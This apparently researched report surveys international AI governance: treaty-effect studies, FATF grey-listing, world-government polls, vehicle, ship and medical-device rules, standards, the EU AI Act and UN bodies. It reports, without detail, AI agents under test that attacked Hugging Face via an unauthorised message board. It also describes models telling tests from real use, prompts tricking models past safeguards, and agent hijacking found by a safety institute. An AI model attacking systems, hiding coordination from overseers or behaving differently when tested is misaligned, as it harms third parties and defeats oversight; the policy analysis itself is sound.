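Researchers tested the usual methods of estimating treaties' effects with the equivalent of a placebo. They added membership in the GATT or its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), to 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of matters that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. Membership should have appeared to matter in nine or ten of the models by chance, but it appeared to matter in about a third of them.

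Trade might really affect some of these outcomes, so Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with the convention on trade in endangered species, which mainly requires licences for certain plants and animals. By the same methods, that convention seemed to reduce infant mortality by 8% and the probability of political instability by 43%. The standard corrections did not eliminate such false results and sometimes created new ones. Chaudoin and colleagues recommend asking how strong the hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be to explain a result away. If weak differences would be enough, readers should not trust the result.

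A treaty can be useful even if it mostly attracts countries that would have complied anyway. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued that this kind of screening explained most of the apparent effect of a commitment that International Monetary Fund members make not to restrict certain payments. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's statistics and replied that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. Screening can also be useful in itself. If two AI developers race only because each expects the other to, as can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement that reliably attracted developers willing to hold back could reassure both without changing either's intentions.

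### A public list of lax countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an informal body with no founding treaty, yet governments around the world have rewritten their laws to satisfy it. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering, with a mandate of one year. It now publishes standards and sends experts to examine each country about once a decade. It puts countries on its grey list if they have serious weaknesses and agree to fix them. It also keeps a much shorter black list, on which Iran and North Korea are the long-standing members, and asks other states to take countermeasures against the countries on it.

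Grey-listing can do harm even though it forbids no transactions, because banks have to check customers in risky countries more closely and may find it cheaper to drop them. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that such lists can change policy through market pressure if the organization issuing them is a credible judge and the countries it monitors compete for capital.

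Several researchers have tried to measure how much money leaves or stays away when FATF gray-lists a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. They also checked whether the missing money had moved to informal channels, and found that unrecorded flows had risen too little to explain the fall. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, looked for a sudden change in inflows when FATF published its decisions, because a country's banking laws do not weaken overnight. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at that point, and countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after they left the list.

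| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki, as Kida and Paetzold report it | Monthly cross-border payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows fall by about 15% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
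| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital and currency data | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of GDP |

The last two estimates both use quarterly GDP, and one is three to six times as large as the other. Morse's result also depends on which countries are included. Missing data left only 656 observations in the main analysis. Adding back the countries that dropped out for this reason raises the number to 2,680 and shrinks the estimated fall to 2–3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A newer method that handles staggered listing dates better also finds no significant effect, but its margin of error for bank flows runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so it would probably have missed a fall of the size Morse reported.

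Interviews with people who help banks screen their customers give another reason for doubt. Banks give FATF's list little weight. They consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, which is far more useful to them than a label on a whole country. Yet finance officials in many countries say they fear FATF's list, and governments have changed their laws to stay off it. The threat may work partly because people believe in it, in which case its effect on policy would be real but could disappear if governments looked at the evidence.

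The list probably reduces inflows to some countries, but nobody has established by how much. This doesn't show that it reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial flows, not money laundering. A country can pass the required laws and do little to apply them.

### What an AI list would lack

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a body can influence states without a treaty and grow stronger over time. It published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after it began, and has revised the process repeatedly since. Its standards are formally voluntary, but they rely on binding national laws. States write the standards into law, and national regulators penalize banks that ignore those laws.

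An AI body that copied FATF's list would first need to be able to judge countries credibly. FATF's examiners work from a common manual of nearly 200 pages and visit the country they are assessing. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a country controls its AI developers well enough, and tests of AI models often fail to predict how the models behave in use.

It would also need listed countries to depend on markets that others control. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, the countries least vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Most of the world's financial power backs FATF, but the two leading AI powers are rivals, and neither would readily let the other help decide whether to list it.

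Finally, money crosses borders through banks, which can refuse a payment. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could play a similar role for developers that rent computing power or import chips. But once a user has downloaded a model, no intermediary can block its use. Like Trager and colleagues' certification plan, an AI list might therefore put useful pressure on middle-sized countries that want foreign chips and data centres, but would have much less effect on the most advanced developers.

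### What people think of a world government

Researchers can randomly vary what people read in a survey, but they cannot randomly assign treaties to states. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, ran such a survey experiment with 42,469 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. One group was asked about a world government without any description of it. Others read that it would be democratic, with elections or other ways for citizens to take part, or that it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues", while national governments kept control of everything else. Some read both descriptions. In the 2021 round, further groups read descriptions that used Covid-19 as the example of a global issue.

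| World government described as | Support, each country counted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| (No description) | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on Covid-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on Covid-19 | 72% | 74% |

In this survey, the public clearly rejected world government only in the United States, although its advocates and opponents have both tended to assume that the public would reject it. Among Americans, 55% opposed even a democratic version limited to global issues, and 70% opposed the version with no description. Support for the democratic, limited version was 56% in Russia, about 71% in China, and between 75% and 82% in seven countries including India, Egypt and South Korea. Ghassim and Pauli found that support was generally higher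 in more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful countries.

Limiting a world government to global issues raised average support by 18 points, with each country weighted equally. This fits the gradualist view that people accept an international body more easily when its mandate is narrow. The limited mandate was still broad, since the examples of global issues included world poverty and international peace.

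The headline figures also make support look firmer than it was. The survey found that 69% favoured a democratic government for global issues, but 28 points of that came from people who only "somewhat" supported it, and the scale had no neutral option. China and India account for about two-thirds of the weight in the population-weighted results, but only about 2,300 people took part there, divided among the different versions. The Covid-19 figures cover only ten of the 17 countries, so small differences from the other figures may reflect who answered.

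### From opinion to policy

Ghassim and Pauli did not ask about AI. Polls on AI show demand for rules but less agreement on who should make them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. The same year, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median shares across countries were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

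General questions like these show little about what people would give up. Ghassim and Pauli's description of a world government mentioned peace and climate change but not taxes or the chance of being outvoted by other countries. The wording matters even in the United States, where other surveys have found majority support for a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global risks.

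Survey respondents may nevertheless be sincere. In the United States and four Western European countries, researchers tested support for a global climate scheme that would cost money, using a method that lets people hide their individual answers. They found no sign that people exaggerated their support to look good. Parties in rich countries still rarely propose such schemes. A voter can sincerely favour a global authority but vote solely on prices, jobs or immigration, so a politician can ignore that voter's views on global authority without losing their vote.

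Public opinion also has the least influence in the countries an AI agreement most needs, China and the United States. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so 71% support among its citizens puts little pressure on them. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so even a clear majority of voters in favour might not be enough. A president can join a non-binding declaration without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it just as easily.

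## Sector regulators and technical standards that already cover AI

A new AI treaty would need the US Senate's consent, but a new safety rule for cars or ships usually does not. States agreed decades ago to let standing bodies write such rules, and transport and health officials can extend the rules to AI without first settling who should govern AI in general. These bodies already have members, staff and approval procedures, and their members' national regulators can keep a product off the market. But so far, most of their work on AI is not binding until a government acts on it.

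| Text | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | 1958 Agreement on vehicles | States that apply it must accept each other's approvals | Due in late January 2027 unless too many states object |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 on automated driving | 1998 Agreement on vehicles | Nobody, until a state writes it into its own law | Adopted in June 2026 |
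| Code for autonomous ships | Resolution of the International Maritime Organization | Nobody, though states may apply it | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 |
| Machine-learning principles for medical devices | None (a forum of regulators) | Nobody directly | Published in January 2025 |

### Driverless cars

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, whose members include the United States, China and Japan. The forum makes its rules for new vehicles under two treaties because countries control car safety in two ways. European states and Japan use type approval, in which an authority approves a model before anyone may sell it. American makers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall later.

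Under the 1958 Agreement, states recognise each other's type approvals, so a carmaker with a German approval can sell the same car in Japan without repeating the tests. The 1998 Agreement, which the United States and China have joined, produces global technical regulations instead. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each member decides through its own lawmaking whether to adopt any of the text and may set stricter rules.

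In June 2026 the forum adopted rules for fully automated driving under both treaties, about ten years after the work began. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gave an expected start date roughly a month away, but the version under the 1958 Agreement takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the draft becomes UN Regulation 185, and any state that objected can stay out. Because silence counts as consent, the forum does not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify each rule.

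A maker has to run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular audits. It has to state the conditions in which the driving system may operate, such as road types, weather and speed limits. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, with evidence from simulations, track tests and real traffic. Once the cars are on the road, the maker has to monitor them and report dangerous events to the authorities. The system should drive at least as well as a competent human, but Sidley notes that the global regulation sets no numerical threshold for this.

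A pass-or-fail road test would be very hard to design. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless system is no worse, a maker would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one by luck. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. After a major software update, the earlier miles might no longer count. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in 2016.

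A safety case avoids the problem by combining several kinds of evidence, and monitoring supplies the missing miles after the cars go on sale. But a safety case leaves much to the judgement of the authority that reads it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that guidance meant to make authorities interpret the requirements the same way still needed refinement in the months after the June vote.

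Differences in judgement matter because a maker can choose which country's authority to approach, and the other states that apply the regulation must accept the result. Type approval failed badly when European authorities approved millions of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. US regulators exposed the cheating in 2015, after university researchers measured exhaust from moving cars. An AI model that can distinguish a test from real use creates the same problem, which is a good reason to monitor driverless cars in traffic.

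There is little evidence yet that the UN rules make roads safer. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It allowed Mercedes-Benz to sell a car in Germany that could drive itself in motorway traffic jams, but too few drivers have used such systems to compare crash rates. The large driverless taxi fleets in American and Chinese cities expanded under national and local permits, so their record doesn't show whether the UN rules improve safety.

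The effect on national law is easier to see. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the global text into its regulations, although American officials helped to write it and supported its adoption. China's delegate, by contrast, told a meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The two countries have still worked out a common method of judging safety in an industry that the US Department of Transportation describes as a race with China.

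### Ships without crews

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which sets minimum standards for merchant ships. Those standards are designed for ships with a crew on board. In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee adopted a separate code for remotely operated ships and ships that can navigate themselves. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and excludes warships.

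IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* says that the state whose flag a ship flies should survey the ship and issue a safety certificate. The state can leave this to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society, a private body that inspects ships. The owner has to describe the limits within which the ship can operate. If the ship can't stay within them, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) adds that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when working from an office on land.

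Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the code, which defines an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. It is therefore unclear whether a fully autonomous function could ever comply. Friedman also asks whether a spill caused by a machine would count as pollution under the law of the sea, which treats pollution as something humans do. It probably would, because the treaty's definition covers what people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and people built the ship and sent it out. The conflict over oversight is harder to dismiss, and it will arise in any rule that requires human control of a system designed to operate without it.

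The code is voluntary, but its drafters wrote it so that states could make it mandatory later. The IMO plans to collect evidence from ships that use it, then adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. That is four years later than the date Cain and Orford (2022) reported in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, which was January 2028. Several delegations now call 2032 unrealistic and suggest 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. At the same meeting, the working group ran out of time before it could discuss how to collect the evidence. The committee will return to this question at its meeting on 14 December 2026.

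The IMO has turned voluntary codes into binding ones before, at very different speeds. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the IMO adopted a safety management code in 1993 and made it mandatory for the first types of ship in 1998. Its dangerous cargo code dates from 1965 and became mandatory only in 2004. These cases weaken the argument that a voluntary rule blocks a binding one, though 39 years would be too long to wait for binding rules on AI.

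A mandatory code would also be much easier to enforce, because ports can inspect foreign ships and detain those without valid certificates, even those from states that never joined the convention. Owners can't escape these inspections by registering in a lax state, since their ships still have to unload somewhere. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent to a port, except perhaps the data centres and chip suppliers that its developers depend on.

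### Medical devices

Medical device regulators cooperate without a treaty. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which began in 2011, includes authorities from the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and Russia. In January 2025 it published ten principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should, for instance, keep test data separate from training data, choose test patients who resemble the people the device is for, and measure both how well the device performs alone and how well doctors perform with it. Three members, the American, British and Canadian regulators, had already agreed on a similar list in 2021, and the forum spread that agreement more widely.

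The principles have no legal force, but the regulators who wrote them have power over devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. In the EU, government-designated private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale.

American law also offers one way for rules to keep up with software. Since 2022 a medical device maker has been able to include a plan in its application that lists planned changes, how it will test each one, and the results the updated device must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. A change outside the plan still needs the regulator's permission. This works because a device that detects tumours on scans has a narrow task, and its maker can describe most useful updates in advance. The developer of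 a general-purpose model often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

Approval has not guaranteed that the devices work. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the devices reached the market through a route that compares a new product with an existing one and often requires no clinical trial. The recalls point to weaknesses in the checks before sale, but they also show that the system catches some mistakes afterwards.

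### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. Most come from private bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. ISO cannot force anyone to follow its standards, but the standards can gain legal or commercial force in three ways.

National or regional law is the most direct way to give technical standards legal effect. EU legislation on vehicles incorporates UN regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU AI Act instead states its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves the details to European standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity",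 so regulators must assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra cost and uncertainty.

Contracts can also make a technical standard binding. A hospital or government department can refuse to buy from suppliers that lack a certain certificate, and an insurer can charge those suppliers more. A supplier that agrees by contract to meet the standard then has a legal duty to its customer, even in a country with no AI law. Standards can spread across borders quickly this way, but only as far as buyers care about them.

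Trade law can also turn a voluntary standard into a constraint on governments. World Trade Organization (WTO) members have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. The EU once allowed only one European species of fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which sold a Pacific species, challenged the rule because a voluntary standard from the UN's food standards body allowed other species to carry the name with a suitable qualifier. The EU lost the case in 2002 and changed its rule.

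A government with a strict law on AI testing might face a similar complaint that a weaker ISO standard would have been enough. The threat is limited for now, because the WTO rule covers goods and may not reach AI used over the internet, and the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019. But the sardine case explains why companies and governments fight over the wording of voluntary standards.

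### Certifying a company or testing its system

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes a management system that requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls from a list, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation does these things. The developer Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

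For the certificate, an auditor checks that the company has a process for deciding which tests to run and what to do about the results, but the standard sets no score that a model must reach. The certificate therefore provides no direct evidence about how any AI model behaves, and two companies could both hold one while releasing models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

The breast implant scandal at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse shows how serious this gap can be. The company sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system, as EU law required. But the company secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence when auditors announced a visit. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later held that such an auditor had no general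 duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. A 2017 EU law made surprise inspections and product tests compulsory.

Product tests alone are not enough either. Volkswagen's cars passed their tests, and a test of one version of an AI model reveals little about how the company will handle the next. The UN driving rules require audits of the company, evidence about the vehicle, and monitoring in traffic. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers the first of these, so it is a much weaker safeguard when a buyer or regulator relies on it alone.

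### Europe's missing standards

The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, began to apply in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The largest set of obligations covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI in products that already need safety approval. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow human oversight. If they don't, they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

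In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the supporting standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because they could not simply adopt ISO's work. ISO/IEC 42001 is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so they had to draft a separate standard on quality management. The draft reached public consultation only in October 2025. That month the two bodies also agreed to skip a final vote on the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

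Delays in writing the standards, which are soft law, then helped postpone the binding law. Most high-risk obligations were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the private committees writing the standards had fallen behind schedule and companies had no standards to follow. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

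The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. That would give public officials more control, but they would still need technical experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. The delay in standards also matters more for AI than it would for cars, because most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess their own compliance. Without a standard, each provider would have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, and regulators would find out only later whether they accepted its interpretation.

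François Guichard, a UNECE official, told The Star's *UN* (2024) that vehicle regulators were settling the rules for automated driving before the products arrived, as they had done for electric cars. This was only partly true, since passengers in Phoenix had been riding in driverless taxis since 2020. But regulators had time because automated driving developed much more slowly than its promoters had predicted. General-purpose AI has developed faster than most predictions.

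Drafters can save time by setting goals rather than specifying techniques, as the ship code and the driving rules both do, because the rules don't need rewriting whenever engineers change their methods. But compliance is harder to check, so disputes over interpretation may take up the time saved.

### Who sits on the committees

Companies have a strong presence in the committees because they employ many of the experts and can pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Industry also takes part in the vehicle forum. At its January 2026 meeting, the carmakers' international association joined the national delegates in welcoming the driving rules.

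This does not prove that companies have captured the process. Regulators need to know what is technically possible, because a standard protects people only if engineers can apply it. Governments also control the final vote at WP.29 and the IMO. The risk of capture is greater in private standards bodies, where a committee may have to decide how much discrimination or error is acceptable. That is a political choice, and few committee members answer to voters. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in European standards work, with some public funding, but they have far fewer people than companies do and generally no vote.

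Poorer countries have even less influence. Kerry and colleagues, who prefer a network of institutions to a central authority, want low- and middle-income countries to have wider access to standards bodies so that the standards are more legitimate and suit different needs. Access would solve only part of the problem. The IMO report notes that many developing countries lack the technical experts and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. The Cook Islands asked how the IMO would help seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, find other work.

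Formal membership can also misrepresent who has influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's shipping capacity, which gives these small states great weight at the IMO. But most of the ships belong to foreign owners, and an American company runs the Marshall Islands registry from Virginia. Better training and funding for delegates would help poorer countries, but it wouldn't remove this kind of commercial influence.

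### Making national rules fit together

Gradualists often answer these objections by pointing to the problems caused by having no common rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, cites collections of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and 200 US laws and regulations. Companies no longer know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Lawmakers face a dilemma, because copying an existing rule entrenches it, while writing a better one adds to the confusion.

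Their remedy is interoperability, both technical and regulatory. Technical interoperability means that different systems can connect and exchange data. Regulatory interoperability means deliberate overlap between rules, as when several countries write the same standard into their laws. Faveri and colleagues expect this to help trade, help new companies enter markets, and stop companies from shopping around for the most convenient regulator. Carmakers likewise feared before the June vote that other countries would block vehicles built for one market, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

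The argument fits a gradual approach because countries can make their rules compatible without creating a world authority. Each keeps its own law, courts and regulators. Common rules may also reduce leakage, because a developer that can use one set of tests in ten countries has less reason to avoid the tests.

But identical rules can still be too weak. Governments find it easiest to agree on rules that require what companies already do, and a business that wants one rule for all markets does not necessarily want a strict one. A shared standard can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts it, as happened when bank regulators let large banks estimate risk with their own models. Kerry and colleagues value duplication partly because it lets governments compare different methods, which full harmonisation would prevent. Governments might sensibly agree early on definitions, measurements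 and incident reports, which let them compare results, and wait longer before agreeing on a single safety test.

Faveri and colleagues also want certification to unify the many standards. That would help only if the certificate covered how AI systems behave as well as how companies are managed. Their plan for standards bodies puts wider representation in the last of its five phases. Unless the phases overlap, poorer countries could join after the others had settled the most important questions.

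### AI that belongs to no sector

Sector regulators work best when a product has a clear purpose. In American and European law, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical use. A program sold to detect skin cancer therefore needs approval, but a general chatbot can advise millions of people about the same symptoms without it, as long as its developer does not market it for diagnosis or treatment.

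Sector rules apply indirectly to some general-purpose models. A carmaker that builds one into a driverless car must show that the whole car is safe, so it has to demand evidence from the model's developer. If many industries made similar demands, developers would have a commercial reason to test more thoroughly. But buyers ask about the risks in their own products, and a carmaker has no reason to check whether the model could also help someone make a biological weapon.

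The EU AI Act partly fills this gap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. The Act is binding regulation of frontier AI without a world authority, but it applies only to models that developers put on the European market.

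A model can also cause harm before anyone sells it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so no regulator of cars, ships or medical devices had authority over them. Extending sector rules to more products would not have changed this. A regulator would need powers over development, including the right to see what a company is testing and to stop an unsafe test.

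## UN bodies, safety institutes and coalitions set up for AI

None of the international bodies that governments have created for AI can demand to see what a company is testing, let alone stop an unsafe test. They publish reports, test results and declarations, and they hold meetings. This work can still lower risk if it leads a developer to fix a flaw or a government to act sooner. Most of the bodies are under four years old, so their output is well documented but there is much less evidence of its effects.

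### Two reviews of the science

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a short declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also commissioned a regular review of the science. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one adviser for the current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the experts who wrote it had the final say over its content.

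The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Particle News' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, from more than 2,600 candidates, and that they will serve until February 2029. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

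The UN's AI panel works quickly by UN standards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took about two years to produce its first report and now takes six years or more for each one. The AI panel also publishes shorter briefs. One came out in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and described how the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

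Under its mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can describe evidence but not recommend policy. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel could therefore write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, but it could not tell governments whether to let companies keep building them. It also found dozens of governance instruments already in use, but they were fragmented and their effects in practice were rarely measured.

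The two reviews overlap a good deal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both warn governments of the same evidence dilemma. The UN panel covers more subjects, including education, jobs and culture. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but only two of the panel's members come from each country. The panel has no right to inspect those companies, so it relies on what they and outside researchers publish. A second report on the same public evidence adds little knowledge, but it may still be worth having because governments that had no part in the first review are more likely to trust one whose experts they approved.

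### What the safety institutes found

National safety institutes run their own tests. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit, and an international network followed in November 2024. The network does not include China. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

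In one joint exercise led by Singapore, institutes from nine of the ten members tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model then judged the answers.

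The safeguards varied in strength by language and by type of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. A developer that tests only in English, or lets a model mark the results, can therefore miss failures that users elsewhere will meet. A single institute would have struggled to run this exercise, which needed fluent reviewers in every language. But neither model was among the most capable of its time, and no developer had to change anything as a result.

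The US institute produced a clearer case of a test that lowered a risk, with more direct evidence than is usual in governance. In 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the systems it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

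The fix depended on OpenAI giving the institute access. A developer that refuses access usually breaks no law, and it may be the developer that most needs testing.

The institutes have continued their technical work despite political changes. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' network later dropped "safety" from its name too. Their continued work supports the gradualist view that small groups of specialists can keep cooperating after their governments have lost interest in the original purpose.

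The summits have changed more. After Bletchley, governments met in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The name changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact". Companies made safety pledges at Seoul, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris. The scientific report and the institutes, which both grew out of the first summit, have so far lasted better than any summit's declaration.

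### The UN's Global Dialogue

The resolution that created the UN panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every state. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society. However, the co-chairs put attendance at 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so some member states may not have attended.

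The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released the main product, an 18-page summary, on 8 September. It is their own account of the discussion, so it doesn't commit any government to anything. They saw four areas of emerging convergence. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop and govern AI. Many speakers also agreed on the protection of children.

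The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard for members to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Few governments would object to protecting children or closing skills gaps, but limits on frontier AI would divide them at once. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes that the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses.

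The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs who are supposed to work towards common understandings on a few priorities. If they succeed, the Dialogue will have reached those understandings ten months after its first meeting, with only four days of formal sessions.

The strongest argument for the Dialogue is that most states had no place in the earlier forums. In 2024, the UN advisory body looked at seven major initiatives and found that 118 of 193 states, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that China is now using this gap to win support. However, all seven initiatives were outside the UN, so the count left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state had adopted. The 61% of states missing from the seven initiatives had no place in the groups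 where rich countries did much of their work, but they were not necessarily excluded from AI governance altogether.

Every state may attend the Dialogue, so including it in a new count would reduce the number of excluded states to zero, even if none of them had gained any influence. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Some also lack the money to attend. Zambia later complained that poorer countries had no secured funds to take part properly in the 2027 meeting.

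*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) still calls the forum a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation narrow. That seems a fair description of its potential, but so far the forum has increased participation without deepening cooperation.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is open to states outside Europe, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, along with Britain and the EU. Signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

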